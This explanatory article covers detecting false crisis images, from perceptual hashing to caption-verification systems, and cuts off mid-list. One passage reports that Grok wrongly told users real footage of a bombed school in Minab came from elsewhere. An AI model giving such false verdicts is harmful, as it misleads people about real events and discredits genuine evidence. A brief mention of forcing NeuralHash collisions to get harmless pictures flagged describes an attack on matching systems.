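# Detecting false images during crises, and the harm done by wrong automated flags

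## What is a false image in a crisis, and what does flagging it involve?

A false image is a picture that misleads viewers about what happened, where, when or to whom. Many such pictures circulate during wars, natural disasters and terrorist attacks, because people want to see what is happening before anyone can confirm it. Platforms, newsrooms and fact-checkers use software to find them, and members of the public ask chatbots whether a picture is real. A system flags an image when it judges it false, or too disturbing to show without warning. Flagging can mean anything from adding a small label to deleting the image. These systems miss some false pictures and also flag some genuine or permitted ones, which engineers call false positives. In a war, a false positive can result in a photograph of a real atrocity being labelled "fake".

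### Five kinds of picture

Software that works well on one kind of image may be useless on another, so it helps to keep five kinds apart.

- An out-of-context image is a genuine picture that someone presents as showing another event, place or date. Early in the war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, an X user posted a photograph of soldiers as proof that Hezbollah and the Lebanese army had captured towns in northern Israel, and PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, traced it to a Hezbollah exercise in May 2023.
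- A conventionally edited image is a photograph that someone has altered with ordinary software, like the flooded subway with an added shark that Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *AMMeBa*, reproduce.
- An AI-edited image is a real photograph that someone has altered with a generative model (software that produces new pictures on request), perhaps to sharpen a blurred face, perhaps to add a fire that never burned.
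- An AI-generated image comes wholly from such a model, like the picture of a distressed girl holding a puppy that, as Yang (2024), in *It's harder than ever to identify a manipulated photo*, recounts, went viral after Hurricane Helene.
- A genuine but graphic image is an unaltered, honestly captioned photograph of something hard to look at, such as bodies in the rubble after an air strike.

Some images don't fit neatly into one of these categories. One picture from the Iran war showed a missile with writing on it. NewsGuard's *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* reports that the original had no writing and predated the war, so the picture was both altered and out of context. A viewer can't easily tell from the image whether a person typed the words in or a model drew them.

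Whether an image was made with AI and whether it is false are separate questions. The Hezbollah photograph was a real news agency picture with a false caption. Retouching doesn't necessarily mislead, either. Yang reports that photojournalists distinguish standard editing, such as adjusting contrast, from manipulation, which changes what the picture contains. A photographer who brightens a night shot of a burning hospital deceives nobody. By the same reasoning, using a generative model to brighten it isn't deceptive either, provided the model doesn't change the content. That is a significant condition, because these models can invent detail as they sharpen an image.

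Even the AI items that fact-checkers examine vary in how false they are. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, examined 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation from January 2025 to March 2026. It rated 94 of them substantively false or misleading and 18 only narrowly inaccurate. The sample included only misinformation, so it excludes the many AI pictures that mislead no one.

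### What the mix has looked like

Two studies give the history. Garimella and Eckles (2020), in *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, joined more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics and collected 1.6 million images between October 2018 and June 2019, a stretch that took in a national election and a military confrontation with Pakistan. Three journalists annotated 2,500 of the images. Together with matches to pictures that Indian fact-checkers had already debunked, this yielded over 800 misinformation images. Old pictures out of context made up about 34% of them, memes with invented quotes or statistics 30%, and simple photo edits 10%. (The paper puts the three together at "almost" 70% in one place and "over" 70% in another; the rounded shares add up to 74%.)

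Misinformation accounted for around 13% of all image shares in the groups. Even with reverse image search and the chat context, the journalists could not tell whether roughly 42% of shares were misinformation without a fuller fact-check. They also found that the same picture could be misinformation in one chat and harmless in another. One photograph, for example, was perhaps misinformation only where someone claimed that it showed the burial of terrorists killed in an Indian air strike.

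Dufour and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied fact-checks instead of chats. Their 83 raters went through 135,838 English-language fact-checks, dating from the 1990s to November 2023, and recorded how each false claim used its picture, taking the fact-checker's verdict as given. About 80% of recent claims relied on some form of media, and by the end of the period video was more common than still images. Among the images, context manipulation (their term for a false statement about what a picture shows, usually an unmodified one) was the most common type at every point with enough data. AI-generated images were rare until the spring of 2023, but by November they were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits.

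Part of that rise reflected fact-checkers' own interest in AI images. Dufour and colleagues found that the number of separate fact-checks per AI image spiked in early 2023, around the time of a viral AI picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, and then fell. They also wrote that no major event dominated by AI-generated media had yet happened.

In June 2025, AI-made videos were the most widespread false content about the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, according to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), whose network of fact-checking organisations reports its output every month. EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025) notes that false stories about earlier wars had mostly relied on pictures and videos taken out of context. AI content was the subject of 147 of the network's 1,502 fact-checks that June, or 10%. The share rose to about 12% in October (210 of 1,722; NewsMeter's *OSINT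 Pulse*, 2025), about 16% in December (252 of 1,605; EDMO, 2026) and 20% in March 2026, the first full month of the new Iran war (338 of 1,690; EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran*, 2026). It dropped in May, then recovered to about 15% in June (210 of 1,361; EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026*, 2026).

Other counts are higher. The British charity Full Fact published four fact-checks of suspected AI content in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025 (*Annual Review 2025*). By October 2026, AI-generated falsehoods made up nearly a quarter of its work (*What's the harm?*, 2026). ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found AI involved in 31% of fact-checked claims worldwide between January and late April (683 of 2,189).

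These percentages cover every topic and every medium, including video, audio and plain text, so none isolates still pictures of crises. They also measure what fact-checkers chose to write about, which is only loosely tied to what people saw. They do show that AI content went from rare to routine among fact-checked falsehoods in about three years, though it remains a minority in every count. Dufour and colleagues had found little sign that news events changed the composition of false media, but events now seem to affect the share of AI content. EDMO attributes the jump in June 2025 to a war, and says the one in June 2026 was probably due to a craze for fake football fans. EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) also lists AI content about floods in Nepal and Tibet among the five most widespread false stories of September 2026.

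### Why a crisis makes checking hard

Fact-checkers normally look for a second source. PolitiFact suggests asking whether a supposedly enormous event that many people would have filmed, such as the sinking of an American aircraft carrier, is shown from only one angle. This test works well in a city with working phones, but a genuine photograph may be the only one if the power is out, the network is down or soldiers have closed the road. Governments can also make real images scarcer. During the 2025 war, Israel asked people not to circulate pictures of the places missiles had hit, and EDMO thinks the scarcity of real images may have helped false ones spread.

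During a crisis, people share old footage as if it were new. Tal Hagin, an Israeli analyst of open-source material interviewed by PolitiFact, saw people in March 2026 passing off Iranian strikes on Israel from April 2024, October 2024 and June 2025 as new. Such clips are hard to refute because much of what they show is correct, including the attacker and the country under attack. Other clips are dramatic but unrelated to the conflict, such as footage of a 2015 warehouse explosion in the Chinese city of Tianjin, or scenes from the war game Arma 3 that people shared as the downing of an Israeli fighter jet.

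Reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online, catches many of these, but it helps much less with new pictures. Dufour and colleagues point out that an AI-generated image has no earlier original to find. Neither does a photograph that a bystander took ten minutes ago, so an empty search result doesn't show whether a picture is real.

Members of the public also spread false images. Virginia Tech's *Fake Hurricane Helene images go viral* describes thousands of well-meaning people sharing invented scenes of the storm, and Yang mentions an animal rescue group in California that posted two AI pictures of dogs stranded on rooftops. Some accounts post false images to make money or to support a side in the war. AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026), published within days of the first strikes on Iran, described recycled images, game footage and AI visuals that often spread faster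 than the facts.

People share false images far more often than fact-checkers publish checks. EDMO's 34 contributing organisations together published 665 fact-checks about the Iran war in March 2026, about 21 a day, and several probably covered the same claims. In the WhatsApp groups Garimella and Eckles studied, users shared known misinformation images more than 2,000 times in one day at the peak of the 2019 India–Pakistan confrontation, and the researchers had labelled only about 0.1% of their images.

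People also come to doubt real pictures. Hany Farid, a specialist in media forensics at Berkeley, told Yang that fakes appear within days of a conflict, "and then the real thing is being claimed as fake". In March 2026 an X account accused *The New York Times* of publishing an AI-generated image of crowds in Tehran, but a photojournalist had taken the picture. A video in which the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, joked about rumours of his death was also called AI-generated, and NewsGuard found it authentic.

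### From posting to flag

By the time an image is flagged, it usually exists in several versions. Someone posts it with a caption, and others crop it, write on it, or post a photo of it on a screen. Dufour and colleagues liken the accumulated layers to sediment. Meanwhile, the platform's software may score the copies for likeness to a known picture, for signs of AI generation, or for gore. Users report some posts, and fact-checkers pick out others. Then either the software acts automatically once a score passes a set threshold, or a person reviews the post first.

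In a practice called rating fan-out, a platform may then copy the fact-check or removal decision to every image that matches the one under review. When Garimella and Eckles used software to group near-identical pictures, their roughly 800 misinformation images represented around 40,000 posted copies, about 50 each. A mistaken decision would be copied just as widely. A correct one can still miss screenshots, which, unlike reposts, don't reflect what the platform has done to the original.

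Different kinds of flag affect a picture differently. A label leaves it in view and adds a notice, often with a link. According to Full Fact, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) directs users outside the United States to fact-checking articles about content that its partners have rated. Meta announced the end of the American programme in January 2025. A warning screen covers a graphic picture until the viewer clicks through. Reduced reach leaves the post unchanged but shows it to fewer people, and its author may never find out. Removal takes the picture off the platform, so any evidence it provided is no longer available there.

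A chatbot's verdict on a post doesn't change the post itself and influences only the person who asked and anyone they repeat it to. In March 2026 Grok, the chatbot on X, told users that real footage of a devastated school in Minab, Iran, came from Pakistan or Afghanistan. EDMO lists this among its members' reasons for distrusting chatbots as fact-checkers.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a system checks 100 images from a disaster, of which 20 are false and 80 genuine, with these results:

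| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False images | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Genuine images | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Recall is the share of false images that the system catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine images that it wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are false, here 16 of 24, or about 67%. So a third of the flags are wrong, even though the system flags only a tenth of the genuine images. Precision also falls as the base rate, the share of all checked images that are false (here 20%), falls.

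Plain accuracy makes such systems look better than they are. This one classifies 88 of 100 images correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would get 80 right. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on fake images and accuracy on genuine ones. This system scores 80% on fake images and 90% on genuine ones, so its balanced accuracy is 85%. A program that never flags anything scores 50%, the same as guessing.

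Most detectors give each image a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system flags it. If the operator raises the threshold, the same system might flag only 12 of the false images and 2 of the genuine ones. Precision rises to 86% and the false-positive rate drops to 2.5%, but recall falls to 60%, leaving 8 false images unflagged instead of 4. The better setting depends on what a flag does, since a platform that only labels flagged images can tolerate more wrong flags than one that deletes them.

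These figures also depend on what the system is designed to detect. Suppose 12 of the 20 false images are old photographs with new captions and 8 are AI-generated. A perfect AI detector would flag the 8 and pass the 12, because they aren't AI-generated. Its maker could truthfully report a recall of 100% for AI-generated images, but someone trying to learn what happened in the disaster needs all 20 false images flagged, and the detector's recall for those would be 40%.

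## How does software recognise a picture it has seen before?

The quickest way to identify a false picture is to find that somebody has already checked it. Platforms keep lists of pictures that reviewers or fact-checkers have judged, and software compares uploads with those lists. The software has to recognise a picture even after routine changes to its file. An app that compresses a photograph changes most of the data in the file, though a viewer sees the same picture.

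Older systems used cryptographic hashes such as MD5, which turn a file into a short code. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different code, so these hashes find only exact copies. A perceptual hash is a short code computed from a picture's appearance, so that similar pictures get similar codes. In August 2019 Facebook published the source code for PDQ, a perceptual hash of its own. *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (Davis and Rosen, 2019) describes PDQ as part of the technology the company used to find duplicates of harmful material such as terrorist propaganda and graphic violence. Because anyone can run PDQ, outside researchers have tested it.

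### From picture to code

PDQ builds on an older hash called pHash, and it works in five steps.

1. It shrinks the picture, discards the colour and blurs what is left into a grid of 64 × 64 brightness values.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns. Some are broad, like a bright sky above a dark street, and some are fine, like the texture of bricks. For one row of N brightness values x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, the strength of pattern k is the sum of xₙ · cos(πk(2n + 1) / 2N) over all n, and a small k means a broad pattern. PDQ does this along both the rows and the columns.
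3. It keeps a 16 × 16 block of the broadest patterns (the low frequencies) and drops the rest, which leaves 256 numbers.
4. It finds the median of those numbers, then writes 1 for each number above it and 0 for each of the others. The result is a code of 256 bits.
5. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions at which their codes differ, a count known as the Hamming distance.

A distance of 0 means that the two pictures have the same code. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) reports that PDQ's developers recommended treating a distance of 30 or less as a confident match. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, because a nearly uniform image, such as a night sky, has too few features for a useful code.

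The table works through steps 4 and 5 with eight invented numbers in place of 256.

| Version | Pattern strengths | Median | Code | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42, 25, −17, 8, −30, −3, −12, 5 | 1 | 11010001 | – |
| Recompressed | 41, 26, −17, 7, −29, −2, −13, 4 | 1 | 11010001 | 0 |
| One small face edited | 42, 24, −16, 8, −31, −2, −10, 6 | 2 | 11010001 | 0 |
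| Cropped | 12, −20, 30, −5, 18, −9, −14, 22 | 3.5 | 10101001 | 4 |

A bit flips only when its number crosses the median. Compression mainly damages fine detail, which PDQ has already dropped, so the numbers barely change. Adding a smile to a small face also barely changes them, so the code can stay the same. Cropping shifts everything in the frame and changes all the numbers, so trimming a strip of empty sky can change the code a great deal.

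### What the threshold lets through

Even a faithful copy usually differs from the original in a few of the 256 bits, because some of the numbers lie close to the median. In *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2023) altered 250,000 photographs from Flickr in several ways and compared each altered copy with its original. Their average differences for PDQ, converted from fractions into bits, are as follows.

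| Change to the picture | Average bits that differ | Average within the threshold of 30? |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality cut to 30% | 2 | Yes |
| Enlarged to 150% | 6 | Yes |
| Reduced to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 18 | Yes |
| Small logo added in a corner | 26 | Yes, narrowly |
| 5% cropped from each side | 83 | No |
| Black border added | 101 | No |
| Mirrored | 127 | No |
| Unrelated picture | 128 | No |

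Of the changes tested, adding a logo was the most like a local edit. The logo was usually a tenth of the picture's height, and results varied so much that many copies with a logo fell outside the threshold.

Dalins and his co-authors, who worked for the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, tested PDQ on 225,887 images from child abuse investigations. After a change of file format, 99.96% of copies still matched. When a large opaque logo was added, a quarter as wide as the picture's shorter side, PDQ missed just over half. Trimming away less than 5% of a picture, or rotating it by more than about five degrees, was enough to push it past the threshold. Most copies with a word written in the corner had hashes that differed from the original's by fewer than 20 bits. These results partly contradict the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American digital rights group, which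 described perceptual hashes in general as coping with rotation but not with superimposed text. Whether added text prevents a match depends on the hash and on how much of the picture the text covers.

An operator could catch more crops by raising the threshold. Dalins and colleagues instead computed extra codes for rotated and flipped versions of each picture and used the closest one. The closest code still differed by about 57 bits on average, so the threshold would have to be near 60, and they warned that a threshold that high would produce more false positives.

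At a threshold of 30, two unrelated pictures are very unlikely to match by chance. They agree on about half their bits, so their distance averages 128, and McKeown and Buchanan measured a standard deviation of about 8. A distance of 30 is about 12 standard deviations below the average. Wrong matches therefore come almost entirely from pictures that look alike, such as a news photograph and a doctored copy of it.

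### Learned codes and reverse image search

In newer systems, a neural network learns which features to use. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and engineers train it until versions of the same picture get similar lists. Apple's NeuralHash, designed to detect known images of child abuse, condenses this list into 96 bits. In McKeown and Buchanan's test, cropping 5% from each side changed about 6% of NeuralHash's bits and 33% of PDQ's. Adding a black border changed 8% and 39%, respectively.

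That tolerance has drawbacks. Distances between unrelated pictures, measured as a share of the code's length, varied about twice as much with NeuralHash as with PDQ, so a generous threshold is more likely to match unrelated pictures. McKeown and Buchanan also cite research in which attackers could make different pictures produce the same NeuralHash code, which someone could in principle use to get a harmless picture flagged. Better handling of crops does not help to tell an original from a doctored copy, since both still show nearly the same scene.

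Reverse image search uses similar techniques to find where a picture has appeared online. A search engine computes codes or embeddings for pictures it finds on the web. When a user submits a picture, the engine returns the closest ones, with links to the pages where they appeared. This works even if nobody has reviewed the picture before. An earlier date can be enough to show that a picture is miscaptioned, because a photograph that was already online in May 2023 can't show an attack in 2026. The first result isn't always the original, and the engine won't find copies in private chats or on pages it hasn't indexed.

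A search engine can return loose matches because a person reads the results and can ignore the bad ones. Software that labels or deletes pictures automatically must be much more accurate.

### When one rating spreads too far

Once fact-checkers have rated a post, Meta automatically labels identical posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to Instagram's *Reducing the distribution of false information*. Meta's *How fact-checking works* says the company may also reduce the reach of near-identical copies, most sharply when the content is rated False or Altered.

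The fullest public account of the process is in *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025), by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. When fact-checkers rate a post, they tell Meta whether the falsehood is in the picture or video, the sound, the caption, or the combination. If they mark only the picture, the rating applies to every post with the same or nearly the same picture. If they mark the picture and caption together, both must match for the rating to apply to another post.

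For an out-of-context image, the second option is much safer. If someone had posted the photograph of the Hezbollah exercise on Facebook with its false caption, and a fact-checker had marked the picture alone as false, the same label could have appeared on the picture in an accurate article about the exercise.

Meta's best-known matching error put a false warning on a genuine news photograph. On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and the photographer Evan Vucci photographed Trump raising his fist, surrounded by Secret Service agents. Somebody altered a copy so that the agents appeared to smile. As PetaPixel's *Facebook Mistook a Real Trump Assassination Photo As Fake* (2024) recounts, a *USA Today* fact-check on 15 July explained that the smiling version was fake. Some Facebook users then saw a notice on the genuine photograph stating that independent fact-checkers had found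 it altered.

Meta published its explanation on 30 July. In *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, Kaplan (2024), the company's vice-president for global policy, said the original label on the doctored picture was correct. Meta's software then looked for identical or almost identical content and copied the label to the real photograph. Kaplan called the differences between the two pictures subtle but important, denied that bias was the cause, and said staff had worked quickly to correct the label. He did not say how many posts carried it. PetaPixel described the photograph as censored, but Kaplan mentions only a label, which would have left the photograph visible.

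Meta hasn't said which hash or threshold it used, but a lower threshold might not have solved the problem. Suppose the smiles changed 6 of PDQ's 256 bits. Lowering the threshold to 5 would separate the two pictures, but it would also miss most thumbnails of the fake, which differ from it by 18 bits on average. The distance measures how much of the picture changed, and a small change can reverse the picture's meaning. A more promising remedy is to add the genuine photograph to the list, marked as permitted, and give each upload the status of the closer entry. This would work only if the platform had the original, and a badly compressed copy might still be closer to the wrong entry.

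### When near-copies escape

Meta applies ratings narrowly to limit such mistakes. It told the Oversight Board that near-identical content has "minor variations in formatting or overlay text" and makes the same debunked claim. It doesn't copy ratings to posts that are merely similar, because a small change in wording can make a false claim true.

In March 2025, after the arrest of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, Facebook users shared a video of a Serbian protest as a rally for him in the Netherlands. It had the caption "Netherland" and added audio of people chanting his name. Fact-checkers rated several versions false. Another version also had a patriotic song, "Bayan Ko", in the background, and Meta's matching technology didn't treat it as a near-copy. That post drew around 100,000 views without a fact-check label, although Meta temporarily showed it lower in users' feeds.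 The same difficulty in matching altered copies arises with still images.

The Board thought the song was a minor variation and that the rating should have carried over. It also accepted that Meta's software might be unable to make that judgment at scale. If the software ignored differences in sound, it could label a video in which somebody talks over the footage to explain that it is fake. Still images raise the same problem. If a newspaper prints "FALSE" across a copy of a doctored photograph, the copy's PDQ hash may be very close to that of the fake, even though the newspaper is warning readers about it.

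Fact-checkers can't find and rate every copy of a video by hand. Rappler (2025), a Philippine news site that checks content for Meta, objected to the suggestion that fact-checkers had chosen not to rate the video. It had published a fact-check on 13 March and rated links to the footage, but said rating every similar copy was "simply impossible". It found more unrated versions only after getting extra keywords from the Board's description of the case.

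The Oversight Board recommended a separate queue for posts that resemble checked content without being near-identical. Meta replied in *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025) that fact-checkers already had a tool showing them posts that might make the same claim. It is reasonable to send loose matches to people and label only close ones automatically, but Rappler's experience suggests that both still miss many copies. In 2026 the Board suspected that narrow matching had also missed an AI-made video of destruction in Haifa, a near-copy of one that fact-checkers had already rated.

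### When the list itself is wrong

Software can match a picture correctly and still remove it wrongly. Meta keeps hashes of pictures it has already judged in databases called Media Matching Service banks. Each bank serves a particular rule, or part of one, and has a set action for matches. The software might delete a match, cover it with a warning screen, or leave it alone because the bank holds permitted pictures. It checks some banks against new uploads only, and others against old posts as well.

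The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how Meta deleted a permitted picture because it matched an entry in an image bank for criminal organisations. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest, showing three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta deleted the post in January 2022. A reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake, even though Meta's process for such banks required two reviewers to agree.

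The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, on violence and incitement. Of the 215 people who appealed against removals of the cartoon, 210 (98%) won. The cartoon still stayed in the bank, so the software could keep deleting it elsewhere. Meta's monitoring system had alerted its engineers to the successful appeals around the time of the Colombian user's removal, but nobody had taken the cartoon out of the bank when the Board raised the case a month later.

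Meta then restored the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties on users' accounts. It barred the Board from publishing the full number of removals. Since the cartoon broke no rule, all the removals were false positives, including those that nobody appealed. Lowering the match threshold would have made no difference, because the software had correctly recognised the picture.

Technical faults can have the same effect on a larger scale. The Center for Democracy & Technology noted that Meta reported restoring more than 413,000 items in early 2022 after a bug in its matching technology. The group recommended automatic removal only for content that breaks the rules in every context, and human review for the rest.

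Meta set out its response in Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023. It described the following measures, some of them already running and others still planned:

- Alerts on most banks detect unusual rises in appeals, and reviewers move wrongly banked pictures into "ignore" banks so that the software leaves future copies alone.
- An "appeals circuit breaker" suspends a group of matching pictures after a small number of successful appeals, until someone reviews it again. Meta expected more teams to adopt it.
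- A "hygiene sweep", then in early testing, looks for patterns in the causes of false positives.
- For some established banks, staff pull out entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review.

The circuit breaker is the most relevant to the cartoon case, where an alert had gone out but nobody acted on it. Suspending the entry first limits the damage until staff respond. This still relies on people appealing, and some users won't bother over a comment that, like the Colombian user's, only three people had seen. Meta kept separate time limits for different banks and declined to publish error rates for each policy, arguing that the figures would mislead without context. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often its banks contain mistakes.

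### Why matching can't catch a new picture

All these systems can only match a picture against ones that people have already judged and listed, so they miss a new fake even if it is obvious to a person. The PDQ hash of a new AI-generated picture of a burning airport, for example, would typically differ from every hash on the list by about 128 bits. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because the new fake isn't a variation on an old one.

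Somebody has to notice a picture, check it and record a rating before the first automatic label can appear, and this delay matters most in a crisis. Meta told the Oversight Board that posts drop out of the fact-checkers' referral queue after seven days because most views come in a post's first few days. A rating recorded on day four may stop later copies, but much of the original audience has already seen the picture by then.

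If a fact-checker rates a picture and its caption together, the software copies that rating only to posts where both match. An old photograph with a different false caption therefore doesn't get the rating, even though the picture matches.

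## How can software tell that a real picture carries a false story?

Software that examines only the picture cannot detect that an old photograph has a new, false caption. Editing detectors look for signs such as inconsistent compression, and AI detectors look for traces that image generators leave behind. A genuine photograph of a flood has neither, even if its caption is false. The error is in the claim about where or when the picture was taken, or whom it shows. *Fact or Fake?* (2026) therefore treats the picture and its claim as a single item to check.

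### Hurricane Sandy and the 97% figure

*Faking Sandy* (2013), by Gupta, Lamba and colleagues, was one of the earliest attempts, and it examined the tweets around the pictures rather than the pixels. The researchers collected about 1.8 million tweets about Hurricane Sandy, which hit the eastern United States in October 2012. Relying largely on a list from *The Guardian*, they found 10,350 tweets that linked to fake pictures and 5,767 that linked to real ones. There were only eight different fake pictures, including sharks in flooded streets.

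The researchers described each tweet by features of its text and of the user who posted it. The tweet features included its length, its capital letters, question marks and hashtags, its positive and negative words, and how often people had retweeted it. The user features included the account's age, its number of followers and whether Twitter had verified it. A decision tree then learned a series of yes-or-no tests that best separated the two groups, such as whether a tweet had more than a certain number of capitals. To measure its accuracy, the researchers took 5,767 tweets of each kind and split them at random into ten parts. They trained the tree on nine parts and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every part.

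The tree classified 97.65% of tweets correctly with the tweet features, but only 53.24% with the user features, barely better than guessing. Poynter (2013), an American journalism institute, presented the result to journalists as a promising way to automate the detection of fakes. It mentioned in brackets the researchers' caveat that many of the tweets were alike.

The caveat is serious because about 86% of the tweets with fake pictures were retweets, which repeat the original wording. If 200 people retweeted the same shark post, a random split would put about 180 copies in the training set and 20 in the test set. The tree could then recognise those 20 by their length and punctuation without learning anything general about fakes. The poor result for user features fits this explanation, because retweets share their text but come from different accounts.

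Boididou, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2014), in *Challenges of Computational Verification in Social Multimedia*, tried to reproduce the result with similar features and their own collection of Sandy tweets. They also ran two harder tests. In one, no picture appeared in both the training and test sets. In the other, they trained the software on the Sandy tweets and tested it on tweets about the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. The table gives the decision tree's accuracy with tweet features.

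| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues: Sandy, random split | 97.7% |
| Boididou and colleagues: Sandy, random split | 81.4% |
| Boididou and colleagues: Sandy, different pictures | 73.8% |
| Boididou and colleagues: trained on Sandy, tested on Boston | 55.1% |

Two other algorithms scored 50% and 59% on the Boston posts. Many of the false posts named innocent people as suspects, and the wording of posts about sharks was little help in spotting them. Boididou (2017) later called the high accuracy from training and testing on the same event "overly optimistic".

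### Testing on unfamiliar events

MediaEval, a series of shared tests for multimedia research, made it standard to test software on unfamiliar events. In its "Verifying Multimedia Use" task, which ran in 2015 and 2016, entrants developed software on posts about some events, then used it to label posts about other events as "fake", "real" or "unknown". *Verifying Multimedia Use at MediaEval 2016* (Boididou, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a photograph of two Vietnamese siblings that people shared as a scene from the 2015 Nepal earthquake. The organisers left out posts that joked about a fake or warned readers about it, which made the task easier than a platform's, because a platform's software must also avoid flagging the warnings.

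Boididou, Middleton and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Information with Multimedia Content on Twitter*, compared three of the entries:

- The source method looked for tweets that called a picture real or fake and credited a trusted news outlet.
- The grouping method pooled the features of all tweets that shared the same picture.
- The retraining method used two classifiers, one for the text and image and one for the account. Where they agreed about posts from the new event, it assumed they were right and trained again on those posts.

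The comparison used the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). The last row of the table is a baseline calculated from the numbers of fake and real posts.

| Method | F1 in 2015 | F1 in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Grouping | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Retraining | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Calling every post fake | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The 2015 results look less impressive when compared with the baseline. A single video accounted for 1,786 of the 2,564 fake posts in that year's test, so a method could do well by classifying that one video correctly. In 2016, two of the three methods did worse than a program that called everything fake.

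Retraining worked well in both years but did worse in a stricter test. The researchers removed near-identical tweets, then tested the method on each of 17 events after training it on the other 16. Its F1 fell to 0.64 and its precision to 0.69, so about three in ten of its flags were wrong. The method also needs a batch of posts from the new event before it can adapt, and there may be few in the first minutes of a crisis.

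### Scoring how well a picture fits its caption

Most of these features describe how people post a picture. Later methods compare the picture with what the caption claims, and the simplest scores how well the two agree. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures and their text from the web, has one network for images and another for text. Each network produces a vector called an embedding, and training moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together. For an image embedding i and a text embedding t, the score is the cosine of the angle between them, i · t / (|i| |t|). A caption about a flood should score higher with a picture of a flood than with one of a football match.

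To train and test such systems, *NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021) mismatched pictures and captions published by four British and American news organisations. Random swaps were too easy, since CLIP could pick the right picture out of five 97% of the time. The researchers instead used software to choose a plausible wrong picture for each caption, such as one showing a similar subject, the same person on another occasion or a similar scene. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after the 2011 tsunami, one method chose a picture of a flood in New York and another chose one of a road wrecked by an earthquake in Chile. They then filtered the pairs until CLIP, without further training, preferred the true picture only half the time.

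After training on all the kinds of mismatch, CLIP classified 66% of a mixed test set correctly. It recognised 76% of genuine picture-caption pairs and 56% of mismatched ones. If it were equally accurate on 100 disaster pictures, 20 of them false, it would flag about 11 false pictures and 19 genuine ones, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

People had a different weakness, which was accepting mismatched pairs. Luo and colleagues showed 200 pairs of pictures and captions to paid workers, with five workers judging each pair, and told them not to use a search engine. The workers averaged 66% accuracy, about the same as CLIP, but they accepted 96% of genuine pairs and caught only 35% of mismatches. They were less accurate when they said a search would help. News captions often mention things outside the frame, so a missing detail doesn't prove a mismatch.

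NewsCLIPpings creates mismatches by attaching an unrelated picture to an existing caption, but someone who wants to pass off an old flood as a new one writes a caption to suit the picture. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) warns that scores on artificial data may not reflect performance on real claims.

### Comparing the claim with web evidence

Since a false caption can fit a picture, other systems look for outside evidence. Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz (2021), in *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking*, ran two searches for each post, using the picture to find text and the caption to find other pictures. Their network then compared the retrieved text with the caption, the retrieved pictures with the posted one, and the posted picture with its caption. If the same photograph appears on an older page about another town, that page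 conflicts with the caption.

Newer systems often give the evidence to a multimodal model, an AI model that takes pictures and text and answers in words. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Drchal, 2026) describes a fairly cheap version that uses one reverse image search per picture and one model query per claim. It came third in the AVerImaTeC competition, which used a collection of 1,297 claims from real fact-checks. The competition counted a correct verdict only if the evidence behind it was also good enough. *MERIT* (2025) describes a longer process, in which a model writes three rounds of three questions, searches the web for answers and reports low confidence when the evidence is thin or contradictory.

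Software may find a news report confirming that a town flooded this morning, but *SAFE-MR* (2026) points out that a report on the same topic doesn't establish where or when someone took the photograph.

*Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on real posts from X. Its labels come from Community Notes, the corrections and context that X users add to one another's posts. The 5,704 posts, about half of them misleading, exclude edited and AI-generated pictures. The paper's system, TRENT, scored highest of the 17 compared. It works in five steps.

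1. A multimodal model rewrites the post as a clear claim, notes who, what, where, when and why, and writes search queries.
2. A text search and a reverse image search return up to ten results per query. The software discards social media pages and outlets with poor credibility ratings.
3. A second model copies out the passages that bear on the claim.
4. CLIP turns the picture, the post's text and the passages into embeddings. A small network makes three comparisons: text with passages, picture with passages, and picture with text. For each pair of embeddings a and b, it keeps a, b, the size of the difference |a − b| and the product of matching entries, which helps it learn signs of contradiction and support.
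5. A final layer converts these numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

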